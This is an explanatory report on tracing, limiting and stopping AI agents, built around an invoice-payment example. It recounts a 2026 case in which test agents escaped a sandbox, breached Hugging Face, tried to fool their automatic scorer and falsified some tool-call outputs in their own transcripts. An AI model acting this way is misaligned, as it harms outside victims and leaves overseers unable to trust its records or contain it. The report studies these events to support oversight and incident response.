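Suppose someone changes the account in record 2 to the correct one, ending in 2207. The hash of record 2 becomes 17d4, but record 3 still contains the old hash, e93f, so anyone who recalculates the chain finds a mismatch. To hide the change, the person must also put 17d4 into record 3, which changes its hash from b08e to, say, 40c6. In a longer chain, they would also have to rewrite every later record.

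A person who controls the whole log can do that, and the rewritten chain will pass every internal check. They can also delete record 3 without leaving a mismatch, because nothing follows it. The company needs to give the latest hash to someone it doesn't control. If the customer already holds b08e, they can detect either change. If the company gives out a hash once an hour, someone could still rewrite the most recent hour of records, which covers about 830 payments on average across all customers.

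Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest keeping these records in a transparency log, an append-only register that is public or shared. The register issues a receipt showing that a record existed in a particular form when the company submitted it. Hardware attestation can also show what software produced the record and how it was configured. For the most important records, they recommend using more than one register and checking that the registers agree.

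None of this shows that the original entry was true. If the agent's software had written 2207 into record 2 while sending the money to 8850, the chain would have preserved the false entry. Rampalli makes this point and warns in the same draft that a reference to a permission doesn't prove the permission was valid. Someone has to look up the permission and check that it covers that action.

A chain also can't show that the software recorded everything. If the software never wrote record 2, record 3 would contain 5ac1 and follow record 1 without a break. Hood's draft treats a broken link as evidence of forgery or omission, but leaving an action unrecorded doesn't break a link.

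### Missing records

Recorders can lose entries unintentionally. *NovaFabric* fails open by default, meaning that if the recorder hits an error, it logs the error and lets the agent continue. A recorder fault therefore doesn't stop the customer's work, but the agent may then act without leaving a full record.

A fault that lost 1% of the invoice company's records at random would lose 20 of version 13's records a day, including on average one record of a wrong payment every five days. But losses are unlikely to be random. If the recorder fails whenever a tool returns an unusual reply, the missing records will be concentrated among the payments investigators most want to see.

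For payments, the company would do better to make the agent write a record before it calls the bank and to block the payment if the write fails. The agent can add the bank's reply afterwards, so a payment with no reply would show up as unfinished. But an outage in the recorder would stop all 20,000 payments a day, so the recorder would need a backup. For harmless steps, such as reading a price list, it makes more sense to let the agent continue if the write fails.

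The best check on completeness is a record that the agent's software didn't write. Kühlewind and Birkholz want services to record requests as they receive them, without relying on the agent's account. They acknowledge that their design doesn't help when a service refuses to record what happened or when all the parties collude. The customer's bank statement is a similar record that already exists. If it shows 51 payments from the agent and the log shows 50, somebody should look for the missing log entry.

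Published work gives little basis for comparing how well recorders perform. Wang and colleagues compiled a 25-row table of benchmarks and found none that tested the full chain of provenance. They chose which benchmarks to include and were the only ones to code them, so they could have missed relevant tests. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's report describes how *NovaFabric* works but leaves its measurements to a companion paper. That paper evaluated an earlier release, and he has not yet repeated the tests since the signing and replay functions changed.

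### Privacy and how long to keep records

The detail that makes records useful to investigators also makes them dangerous if they leak. An invoice agent's inputs can include names, addresses, bank details and confidential prices. The model's reasoning and the results of tool calls may repeat this information.

The company can reduce the risk by keeping the invoices in a separate store with tighter access. The chain would hold the version, time, task reference and a hash of each input, so the company could delete an invoice without breaking the chain. Slides presented at the IETF describe a related approach for agent conversations, in which an operator removes one entry that contains personal data and keeps the rest of the trace.

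Hashing alone doesn't hide short or predictable data. An eight-digit bank account number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes to find the match. Adding a long random value before hashing, known as salting, prevents this as long as the value stays secret. Even then, an entry in an outside register reveals that something happened at a particular time.

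Storage costs are a weaker reason to discard records than the harm that leaked documents could cause. If each entry in the chain took 2 kilobytes, the invoice agent's 20,000 payments a day would produce about 15 gigabytes a year. Keeping half a megabyte of documents and prompts for each payment would take about 3.7 terabytes a year, which a company of this kind could still manage.

Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping conversation records for at least 12 months because that meets the most common requirement among the compliance rules they compared. But a single period does not suit every record. The record of which version made a payment contains little personal data, and an auditor or a court may ask about it years later. The full text of a prompt contains much more personal data and is much less useful once the customer has checked the payment.

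The company could sensibly keep the short entries for as long as someone could dispute a payment, and the contents only for as long as faults usually take to surface. If suppliers normally complain about a missing payment within 60 days, deleting the contents after 30 would destroy the evidence before most complaints arrived. When a complaint arrives, the company should suspend deletion of the records for every payment made by the same version, since other customers' records may contain the same fault.

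### What the bank and the payee can see

The paper supplier sees only that €1,840 hasn't arrived. The owner of the account ending in 8850 sees an unexpected deposit with the customer's name on it. The bank sees the customer's account, the login and the instruction it received. They may not know that an agent made the payment, and none of them can tell that it was version 13. Even if the agent identifies itself when it connects, a gateway between it and the bank may end that connection and open another, so the bank doesn't receive the identity sent over the first.

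For a single wrong payment, the supplier and the account owner can complain to the customer, whose name they already have. The bank has a harder problem when several customers are affected. Suppose eight of the 40 customers on version 13 use the same bank. It would process about four wrong payments a day from them, and each would look like an isolated mistake by a different business. If every payment instruction carried the release hash 91fe, the bank could see that they all came from the same release.

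To send a useful complaint, the bank would need the payment's reference and time, an identifier for the release and a contact at the firm responsible for it. Hood's Owner-ID would supply a contact, but only for one accountable party. If that party is the customer, the customer must pass the complaint to the software company, which may have to pass it on to the model's developer. Adding a contact for the software company would let the bank send the complaint there directly.

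These identifiers can also leak information. An attacker could use a public release hash to find which businesses run a version with a known flaw. A shared trace identifier creates the same tracking risk as Chan and colleagues' IDs, and the delegation chain can reveal who took part earlier. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service when services don't need to compare records. The software company could likewise give each bank its own code for release 91fe. The bank could still group the four wrong payments and report them, and only the company could translate the code back into version 13.

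## Trace a harmful act back to a version: the cases of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had a detailed log of what the agents did but did not know whose they were. Although OpenAI had detailed records of its own agents' work, it did not connect them with the break-in until a week after it ended. The two companies identified the source on 20 July, when they realized they had both found the same stolen credentials.

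The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI explains that it switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do, and ran the test in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents began reaching the internet on 8 July and were inside parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

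### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports more than 17,000 logged events. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later count of about 17,600 recovered actions. Hugging Face used AI agents to sort the log and says this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines.

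Hugging Face worked out from the log what the intruders had done and which credentials they had touched, but it could not identify the model. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one, and both guesses were wrong.

The agents had used accounts belonging to Hugging Face's users and sent traffic through other companies' services, so many of the names in the log were bystanders' names. The hostname of an OpenAI server also turned up in the investigation, though neither company has said when. The hostname was weak evidence of who started the traffic, because a hostname shows only where traffic passed. OpenAI could have been another victim.

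### How OpenAI made the connection

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. Its report dates this contact to 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

The successful search began at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research servers. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test runs that afternoon. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account at another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in, and its investigators had also found the same account.

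OpenAI therefore needed about a day from the alert, but nine days had passed since the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems. The alert was also partly luck, because it concerned an attack on OpenAI itself, six days after the agents had lost access to Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have had no reason to look.

Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different internal model and reused material left by earlier agents. An investigator who examined only the agents running on the day of the alert could have blamed the wrong model.

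Earlier, on 27 June, an alert had led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages through an internal server. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after that server had failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not see the significance of the messages, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs the company missed or failed to act on. In June, at least, responders easily traced the activity to the right test run, but they let it continue.

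OpenAI now has a monitor that reads its models' reasoning, and says the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, and no outsider has confirmed it.

### Attribution and disclosure

A developer attributes an act when it works out that its own agents were responsible, and discloses it when it tells the victim or the public. OpenAI attributed the act to its agents on 20 July and informed Hugging Face the same day. It told the public a day later, in its first notice (OpenAI, 2026). Other cases show why attribution and disclosure dates need separate columns.

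| Incident | Act | Discovery by the victim | Attribution by the developer | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, source unknown; 20 July by OpenAI to Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI to the public |
| OpenAI's own servers | 19 July | 19 July | 19 July | By 5 August |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | | | 10 September, to the government |

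Hugging Face said only that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", but it reported cutting off access on 13 July. On 19 July OpenAI was both the developer and the victim, so it had the alert and the records of the test runs, and could trace the activity within hours.

An agent accessed the Medicare portal, part of Australia's public health insurance system, 84 days before the government learned of it. Those 84 days include the time before anyone noticed the access, the time spent tracing it and any delay in reporting it, so they don't show how long the tracing took. If the developer knew within a week, it kept quiet for eleven weeks, but if it found out on 9 September, it was slow to detect the access and quick to report it. Better record-keeping would help only with slow detection.

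### Sorting 1,200 agents

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests, so knowing that its agents were responsible was not enough to identify which ones. It invited researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices.

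The researchers had two main sets of records. One came from the server that the agents had used as a message board. It held about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million were messages or fragments of files that agents had posted for each other. Reassembled, these made more than 70,000 messages and files. The other set was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's reasoning and actions. From these, the researchers estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack.

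Choosing the transcripts was difficult. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers tried to match messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, most of the writers were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated the share covered at roughly 30%. It then searched for every ExploitGym transcript from those dates that mentioned the message board, which the agents had all visited, and found 1,196. Unlike the first search, this simpler one didn't depend on agents having left signs that investigators already recognised.

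To test the fuller set, the researchers picked 100 messages at random. They traced 93 to a particular agent and action, traced six more to an agent but not to the exact action, and could not explain the last one. They concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity but, because individual transcripts had gaps, only a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

Several gaps in the records slowed the work. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated those from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests the typical error was 12 seconds, but where clock readings were sparse an estimate could be off by hours. The agents had also chosen their own names. For most of the investigation, the researchers thought the label "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of a project, and they learned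 only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A record with a time and an assigned identifier for each action would have prevented both problems.

No person could read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the researchers delegated most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for one draft chart. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but said they could not be confident that they would detect them.

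### Which version acted

Wijk and colleagues attributed about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. This attribution identifies the models involved, but a model is only one part of an agent version.

The GPT-5.6 Sol agents in the test lacked the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work in the public product, and they had different instructions. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software of OpenAI's programming product Codex, the rate could fall to less than 1% of that in the test setup. The result is preliminary and comes from the company itself, but it suggests that a record containing only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would be identical for two agents that behave very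 differently.

OpenAI also had trouble listing every copy of the research model. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used that family of models. They then found another saved variant, which received little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

### What stayed unclear

The two August reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their test problems. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents already had a way to produce the right answers but expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating.

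The reports are also hard to reconcile about whether the records are accurate. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified the output of some of their own tool calls. All the cases they found were small experiments. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The companies' statements may refer to different logs, but the transcripts with false entries were the ones OpenAI gave to its outside investigators.

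The message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out.

The investigators also could not run the research model again to see whether it would repeat the behaviour under other conditions, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was sensible containment, but it left them with only transcripts. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping one copy that approved investigators can run in isolation.

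The inquiry's scope left other questions open. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The researchers did not examine OpenAI's response or the later attack on its servers, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

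They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's own review found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the research model's training runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine such causes too, which could take weeks or months.

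### From test agents to agents in use

Most of the agents in the 2026 incidents were being tested or used internally. Besides the Hugging Face case, Anthropic models breached three organisations, and another incident occurred while Irregular, an AI security company, was testing Google's Gemini. These cases can't show how often agents sold to customers cause harm, because tests may remove safeguards or set tasks that no customer would.

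The records of a customer's agent would be harder to search. OpenAI was developer, deployer and host at once, so it could search the transcripts, including the models' reasoning, without asking anyone's permission. The invoice agent's records could be split between the software company, its model supplier and 400 customers, some of whom might refuse to share theirs. Its payments should be easier to trace, though, because a payment agent works through accounts that the bank already knows and has no reason to send payments through strangers' computers.

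The two companies' method does apply to a misdirected payment. Each company held half of the evidence, and they matched the halves using a detail that appeared in both. The bank's reference number could be that detail if the software company had stored it with the version's identifier. Somebody at the bank would also need to know whom to ask. Otherwise, the software company would have to wait for an alarm of its own, as OpenAI did. If it took nine days to realise that its agent was at fault, version 13 would misdirect about 180 payments in that time, 160 of them before the search began.

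## Keep running agents within limits

A limit on a running agent can prevent harm before anyone knows something is wrong. The software company might need nine days to trace the misdirected payments to version 13, but a limit set at release would apply from the first payment. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, lists the usual limits: restricted credentials, permissions for each tool, spending caps, isolated execution and human approval for irreversible actions. Most of these come from ordinary computer security.

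### Limits on a single agent

Each copy of an agent should have its own credentials, the keys or certificates it uses to log in to other systems. If customer 31's copy misbehaves, the bank can cancel that copy's access and leave everything else running. If the agent shares the "accounts-payable" login, cancelling that login also stops the old payment script and the clerk's spreadsheet. Credentials can also be set to expire, which Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* so that agents don't run for ever. However, the company has to issue and renew credentials for 400 copies, and if the renewal service fails, agents that are working properly stop too.

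Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates an agent's authority into the data it may read, what it may infer, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. A company can restrict one of these and overlook another. Naik and colleagues give the example of an agent that only writes reports but whose database login can also delete tables. The invoice agent needs to read suppliers' bank details but not to change them.

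A narrower permission would have made version 13's fault harmless. If the payment tool had accepted only the account listed for each supplier in the database, it could not have sent the paper supplier's €1,840 anywhere else. But staff would then have to enter every new supplier and account change themselves. Someone also has to think of the check in advance, and it would not catch a version that paid the right supplier twice. The rest of the example assumes that the company had no such check.

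A network limit is a list of the addresses an agent may contact. The invoice agent needs to reach its model, the supplier database and the bank. If an invoice contains hidden instructions to send the customer's price list to a stranger's website, the limit blocks the transfer. The company has to keep the list current, because the agent can't fetch invoices from a supplier's new portal until somebody adds the address. Network limits can fail, as OpenAI found in July, so the company should also monitor for forbidden traffic.

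Caps on spending and on the number of actions limit the damage when an agent runs out of control. Naik and colleagues describe a tool error that makes an agent retry all night, calling its model tens of thousands of times. A copy of the invoice agent makes 50 payments a day on average. If it is limited to 100 payments a day of at most €2,000 each, it can send out no more than €200,000 a day. But version 13 sends its wrong payments in normal amounts and at a normal pace, one every two days per customer, so no cap would stop them. The limit of 100 payments a day would also block some of the payments of a customer that had 150 invoices due at the end of the month.

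Human approval can catch an error that no rule anticipates, but it takes a lot of staff time. If each approval takes one minute, approving 20,000 payments a day takes 333 hours, the work of about 42 people. Companies can reserve approval for unusual cases, such as the first payment to a new supplier. If those make up 2% of payments, one person can approve them all in under seven hours. But the paper supplier's invoice was routine, so the agent would have paid it without asking for approval. Even if someone had reviewed the payment, they would have needed to see both account numbers to spot the problem, because the supplier's name and the amount were correct.

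Some agents write and run short programs, for example to read an invoice in an unfamiliar format. Isolated execution means running those programs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment without access to the host computer's files or passwords. A faulty clean-up script can delete only what is in the sandbox. Each sandbox takes time and computing power to set up, and someone has to decide which files to copy into it. Sandboxing doesn't limit payments that the agent sends through its approved payment tool.

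Limits in the code don't always work in use. For instance, a setting may switch off an agent's approval step in production. Naik and colleagues therefore reserve higher ratings for agents whose limits someone has tested in actual runs. To test a limit on run length, the tester gives the agent a tool that always fails or a goal it cannot reach, and repeats each scenario at least five times. The limit must end the run every time. To test isolation, the tester runs at least ten programs that try to read the host's secrets, write files outside their workspace or open a network connection.

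### Releasing a version to a few customers first

The company gave 40 of its 400 customers version 13 before releasing it to the rest. A staged release like this limits harm less than it might seem.

If a share p of payments is wrong and errors occur at random, the chance that n checks find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error when 1% of payments are wrong, staff need

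n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

checks, or about 300. Staff check one payment in 20, and the table assumes that the company needs another 12 hours to stop the version after they find an error.

| | Released to 40 customers | Released to all 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments a day | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Payments checked a day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time to check 300 | 3 days | 0.3 days |
| Wrong payments by then | 60 | 60 |
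| Wrong payments in the next 12 hours | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 70 | 160 |

A full release makes wrong payments ten times as fast as a staged one, but staff also complete 300 checks ten times as fast, so about 60 wrong payments go out before detection either way. The staged release prevents 90 wrong payments, all of them between detection and the time the agent is stopped.

The figure of 60 hardly depends on how common the fault is. Staff would need about 3,000 checks to find a fault that affected one payment in 1,000. In a staged release, that would take a month instead of three days, but the fault would still misdirect about 60 payments. These figures are cautious, because on average staff would find the first error from the more common fault after about 100 checks, when 20 payments had gone wrong.

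To reduce the harm before detection, staff have to check a larger share of version 13's payments. If the company moved half of its 1,000 daily checks to that version, staff would check one in four of its payments and reach 300 checks in 0.6 days, after about 12 wrong payments. Checking one in four after a full release would take 5,000 checks a day, so a staged release makes closer checking more practical. However, moving the checks would leave version 12 with only one check in 36 payments.

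The choice of customers matters too. If none of the 40 pays suppliers abroad, a fault that affects only foreign accounts will not appear until the company releases version 13 to everyone. If version 13 repairs a security flaw, the other 360 customers still have the flaw while they wait.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops an agent, or a group of agents, when a measured value crosses a set limit. If a breaker stopped version 13 within minutes of the checkers' first error, both totals in the table would fall to about 60.

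For a single agent, a natural place for the breaker is a gateway that all the agent's requests pass through, where a fault in the agent's own software can't disable it. Sherlock suggests watching such a gateway for sudden jumps in the number of calls, unusually large data transfers and repeated permission refusals. Version 13 would show none of these signs, because it does nothing out of the ordinary.

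To catch version 13, the company would need a breaker for the whole group that adds up errors by release hash. Staff check only two or three of each copy's payments a day, so they would find an error in any one copy about once every 40 days, but about one a day across all 40 copies.

The company then has to choose how many errors trip the breaker. Suppose suppliers' own typing mistakes cause errors in one payment in 1,000, whichever version is running. If a single error in 300 checks trips the breaker, it will stop a sound version 26% of the time. Requiring two errors reduces false alarms to about 4%, but the chance of stopping version 13 within 300 checks falls from 95% to 80%.

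The measure that triggers an alarm may not show whether the alarm is false. A customer's copy that makes 150 payments in a day may be stuck in a loop, or it may be paying month-end invoices. Counting payments per invoice would distinguish the two, because a loop pays the same invoice repeatedly. A group of copies can also trigger a false alarm, for example if the bank changes its payment system overnight and every copy starts receiving refusals. If versions 12 and 13 fail equally often, and neither has changed, the cause is probably outside the agent. A breaker that counted refusals without comparing versions could stop all 20,000 payments a day.

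A breaker can tighten a limit before it stops anything. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends rules that become stricter when there is uncertainty or a suspected attack, because permanently strict rules also block harmless work. After one error, the breaker could hold every payment from version 13 for approval. At one minute per payment, approvals would take about 33 hours of work a day, which four or five people could manage until the company knew more.

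People also need the power to trip the breaker, since they may learn of a fault in ways a gateway doesn't measure, such as a phone call. IT Brew asks whether this power belongs to the software's vendor or to the customer's head of IT. In the invoice case both can have it, so that each customer can stop its own copy and the software company can stop a whole release. People who have the power may still not use it, as when OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue in June. Written limits would at least give staff something besides their own judgement to act on.

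### Stop functions in ratings, guidance and hardware

AgentStripes, a scheme by Naik and colleagues, rates 40 properties of each released agent version and gives the version zero to seven stripes. One property is an emergency stop, which means that a person can halt the agent quickly and that halting it actually stops the ongoing work. The scheme treats the emergency stop as an emerging practice that counts only when it raises the score, so a version without one could still earn all seven stripes. A version must have an adequate limit on how long it runs to earn more than one stripe.

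That order of priorities suits an agent that might get stuck in a loop. It suits the invoice agent less well, because version 13 finishes every task on time but someone still has to stop it. Naik and colleagues set the priorities by their own judgement and have not yet tested whether agents with more stripes cause less harm.

In the United States, NIST had published no requirements under its agent standards initiative by mid-October 2026, according to Naik and colleagues. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill introduced in September, would have NIST write standards and guidelines for controlling agents. In Singapore, IMDA's framework already provides non-binding guidance on access limits and human approval.

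Advice published in August by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre deals more directly with emergencies, according to *AI’s kill switch*, an opinion article in Gulf News. Besides stopping the agents' own processes, emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers running their models. If the software company cut off version 13's access to its model, the agent could not work out another payment, even if part of its software kept running.

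Hardware makers have also begun to offer containment. Nvidia launched Sentry on 28 September 2026, and IT Brew describes it as hardware-level protection that aims to monitor agents and quarantine any that go outside their boundaries. No independent test appears to have measured how often it misses such an agent or quarantines one that is working properly. Even if Sentry worked perfectly, it would probably not detect version 13, because that version sends its wrong payments to the usual bank through the usual tool.

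### What surveys of agents have found

Most of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied had a documented stop function, but only nine had documented sandboxing. Three programming agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, while four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five agents gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had begun. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a usage limit.

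The researchers read public documents and did not test the agents. A developer may have controls that it has not described, and a stop button described in a manual may not work. The findings date from the end of 2025, and the AI Agent Index website still listed that edition as current in June 2026, so there is no later count to show whether the agents now in use do better.

Naik and colleagues looked at code as well as documents, for 30 popular open-source agent projects.

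| Limit or stop function | Adequate or better | Weak or absent | Undecided or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can pause or stop a run from outside | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| Runs have a limit on steps, time or spending | 23 | 3 | 4 |
| Approval or another control on actions with real effects | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Least privilege | 14 | 14 | 2 |
| Emergency stop that halts ongoing work | 13 | 10 | 7 |
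| Isolated execution | 7 | 16 | 7 |
| Restricted network destinations | 5 | 9 | 16 |

Most of these projects let a person interrupt a run, but far fewer limit what the agent can do before then. There are 24 projects with a way to interrupt a run, but only 13 with an adequate emergency stop. The difference matters because an agent may stop taking new steps while work it has already started continues.

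Some limits are switched off by default, so a company that keeps the default settings will not have them. The sample included seven frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents. Three of them failed only one compulsory safety check each, because the customer has to turn the safeguard on: approval in LangGraph, a step limit in Agno and sandboxing in OpenAI's Agents SDK.

These counts are rough. Language models made the ratings from a selection of each project's files, and nobody ran the agents to see whether the limits held. When the selection of files changed between two rounds of rating, only 11 of 22 projects received the same number of stripes. The projects were also chosen for their popularity and do not represent agents in general.

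### Local limits and a central stop

In 2026 politicians proposed "kill switches" for advanced AI, and critics replied that these would not work. The opinion article *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026) rejects kill switches but still considers containment possible. The Indian Express (2026) lists several objections. AI systems run in many data centres with backup equipment, so they cannot be shut down from a single point. A sudden shutdown could disrupt the services that depend on them, and hackers might take over the switch. It is also unclear who should control it. The newspaper reports that most experts consider kill switches impractical, but it cites no survey.

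These objections are strongest against a switch that would stop every copy of a model in the world. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, a company that helps businesses see what their agents are doing, tells IT Brew that using one would be like trying to shut down the internet globally. He advises companies to control their own agents and keep other people's out. Rebholz has a commercial interest in that advice, but he is right to distinguish a company's own agents from everyone else's. The software company can find and stop every copy of version 13 because it hosts them all.

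Even there, stopping an agent may not cancel the instructions it has already sent. In Gulf News's example of a payment agent, staff still have to find out after the stop whether each payment is pending, has been completed or can still be halted. Stopping version 13 would prevent the next wrong payment, but staff would still have to check the payments it had already ordered.

This is a reason to have local limits as well as a central stop. Checking every payment against the supplier database would have prevented the 60 wrong payments made before anyone noticed the fault, which a central stop could not have done. But if version 13 had paid the right suppliers twice, the check would have let the payments through, and the company would have needed to stop the version everywhere at once. Darren Guccione, the head of Keeper Security, takes a similar view in ITPro, saying that a kill switch would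 not make AI secure by itself but would set an emergency baseline for developers to meet.

The risks of misuse and disruption grow with the number of agents a switch controls, so the company can set different rules for different switches. A mistaken stop of version 13 affects 40 customers, who can return to version 12, so one on-call engineer could reasonably order it alone. A stop for all 400 customers delays more than 800 payments an hour, so it makes sense to require a second person's agreement. If a fully released version had the same 1% fault, about eight more wrong payments would go out for each hour spent finding that second person.

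## Decide whether to restrict, roll back or shut down

A checker finds that version 13 sent a payment to the wrong account. The cause might be a fault in the version or a supplier's typing mistake, and finding out could take days. Meanwhile, the company has to decide what to do with the 40 copies still running.

### Six responses, from mild to severe

The figures in this table assume that the fault is real and that staff have confirmed errors for ten of the 40 customers.

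| Response | Applied to the invoice agent | Payments the agent still makes a day | Wrong payments a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit some users | The ten customers lose access to version 13 | 19,500 | 15 |
| Disable a capability | Version 13 prepares payments, but clerks send them | 18,000 | None, if clerks check the account numbers |
| Slow the service | Each copy of version 13 makes at most 10 payments a day | 18,400 | 4 |
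| Roll back | The 40 customers return to version 12 | 20,000 | None, if version 12 is sound |
| Suspend | Version 13 makes no payments until it passes new tests | 18,000 | None |
| Shut down | The agent stops for all 400 customers | 0 | None |

A more severe response can disrupt customers less. A rollback removes version 13 entirely, but if version 12 works, customers notice the rollback less than they would a slower service.

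*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out most of this range for developers of the most capable AI models. It focuses mainly on catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen. Its five categories are restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use a model, restrictions on its capabilities, restrictions on its uses, and shutdown. It treats rollback as a fallback for customers who lose the newer model, not as a separate category. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, lists fewer options. It would require developers to "throttle, suspend, or shut down" dangerous systems, according to ITPro.

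O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages:

1. Preparation: the developer works out what could go wrong, sets triggers, assigns responsibilities and arranges fallbacks.
2. Monitoring and analysis: staff collect data on the model and sort real incidents from false alarms and approved tests.
3. Execution: the developer judges how severe the incident is, alerts the authorities, contains the harm and starts to fix the cause.
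4. Recovery and follow-up: the developer tests the repair, decides whether to restore the service, compensates customers and investigates why nobody caught the problem earlier.

Containing harm can be much faster than fixing its cause. A developer can disable a user's account in minutes, but retraining the model to refuse that user's requests, and testing it, may take weeks. The framework applies only where the developer controls access to the model, so it offers little help with open-weight models. It is based on practice in other industries and on invented scenarios. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), repeats that developers need thresholds and continuous logging to support these measures.

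### When acting is worth the cost

The company can compare the cost of acting with the loss it would prevent. If p is the chance that the alarm is right, L the loss from waiting another day and C the cost of acting, then acting pays when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose an alarm indicates that version 13 is faulty. If the alarm is right, running the version for another day will lose $20,000, or $1,000 on each of 20 wrong payments. Suspending it costs $10,000 in delayed payments and extra work, so suspension is worth doing if the alarm is more than 50% likely to be right. Rolling back to version 12 costs only $1,000, so it is worth doing if that likelihood is above 5%.

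To see how much evidence that requires, assume that one release in 50 has a fault like this, so the odds that version 13 is faulty start at 1 to 49. As before, staff check 100 of its payments a day and find errors in 1% of payments from a faulty version and 0.1% from a sound one. Finding one error in a day's 100 checks is then about four times as likely if the version is faulty, which raises the odds of a fault to about 4 to 49.

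| Evidence so far | Chance that version 13 is faulty | Does rollback pay? | Does suspension pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks yet | 2% | No | No |
| Day 1: 1 error in 100 checks | 8% | Yes | No |
| Day 2: 2 errors in 200 checks | 25% | Yes | No |
| Day 3: 3 errors in 300 checks | 58% | Yes | Yes |

A working fallback lets the company act on the first error instead of having to wait two days for the third, a delay that costs $40,000 if the fault is real. The company will sometimes roll back a sound version because of a supplier's mistake, but with the fallback each false alarm costs $1,000 instead of $10,000.

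The calculation assumes that the action stops the loss immediately and that whoever decides counts everyone's losses. Suppose customers bear $18,000 of the $20,000 daily loss, while the company bears the other $2,000 and pays the full $1,000 for a rollback. If the company counts only its own money, it will wait until the alarm has a 50% chance of being right.

### Triggers and authority

O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle responses, such as filtering a model's outputs, and a high one for shutdown. That makes sense when the possible losses are similar. But if a fault could lose $1 million a day, a $10,000 suspension would be worth its cost at a 1% chance of that fault. They also warn that setting the threshold too high could be catastrophic. A trigger should therefore depend on the possible harm as well as the strength of the evidence, much as regulators classify product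 recalls by severity.

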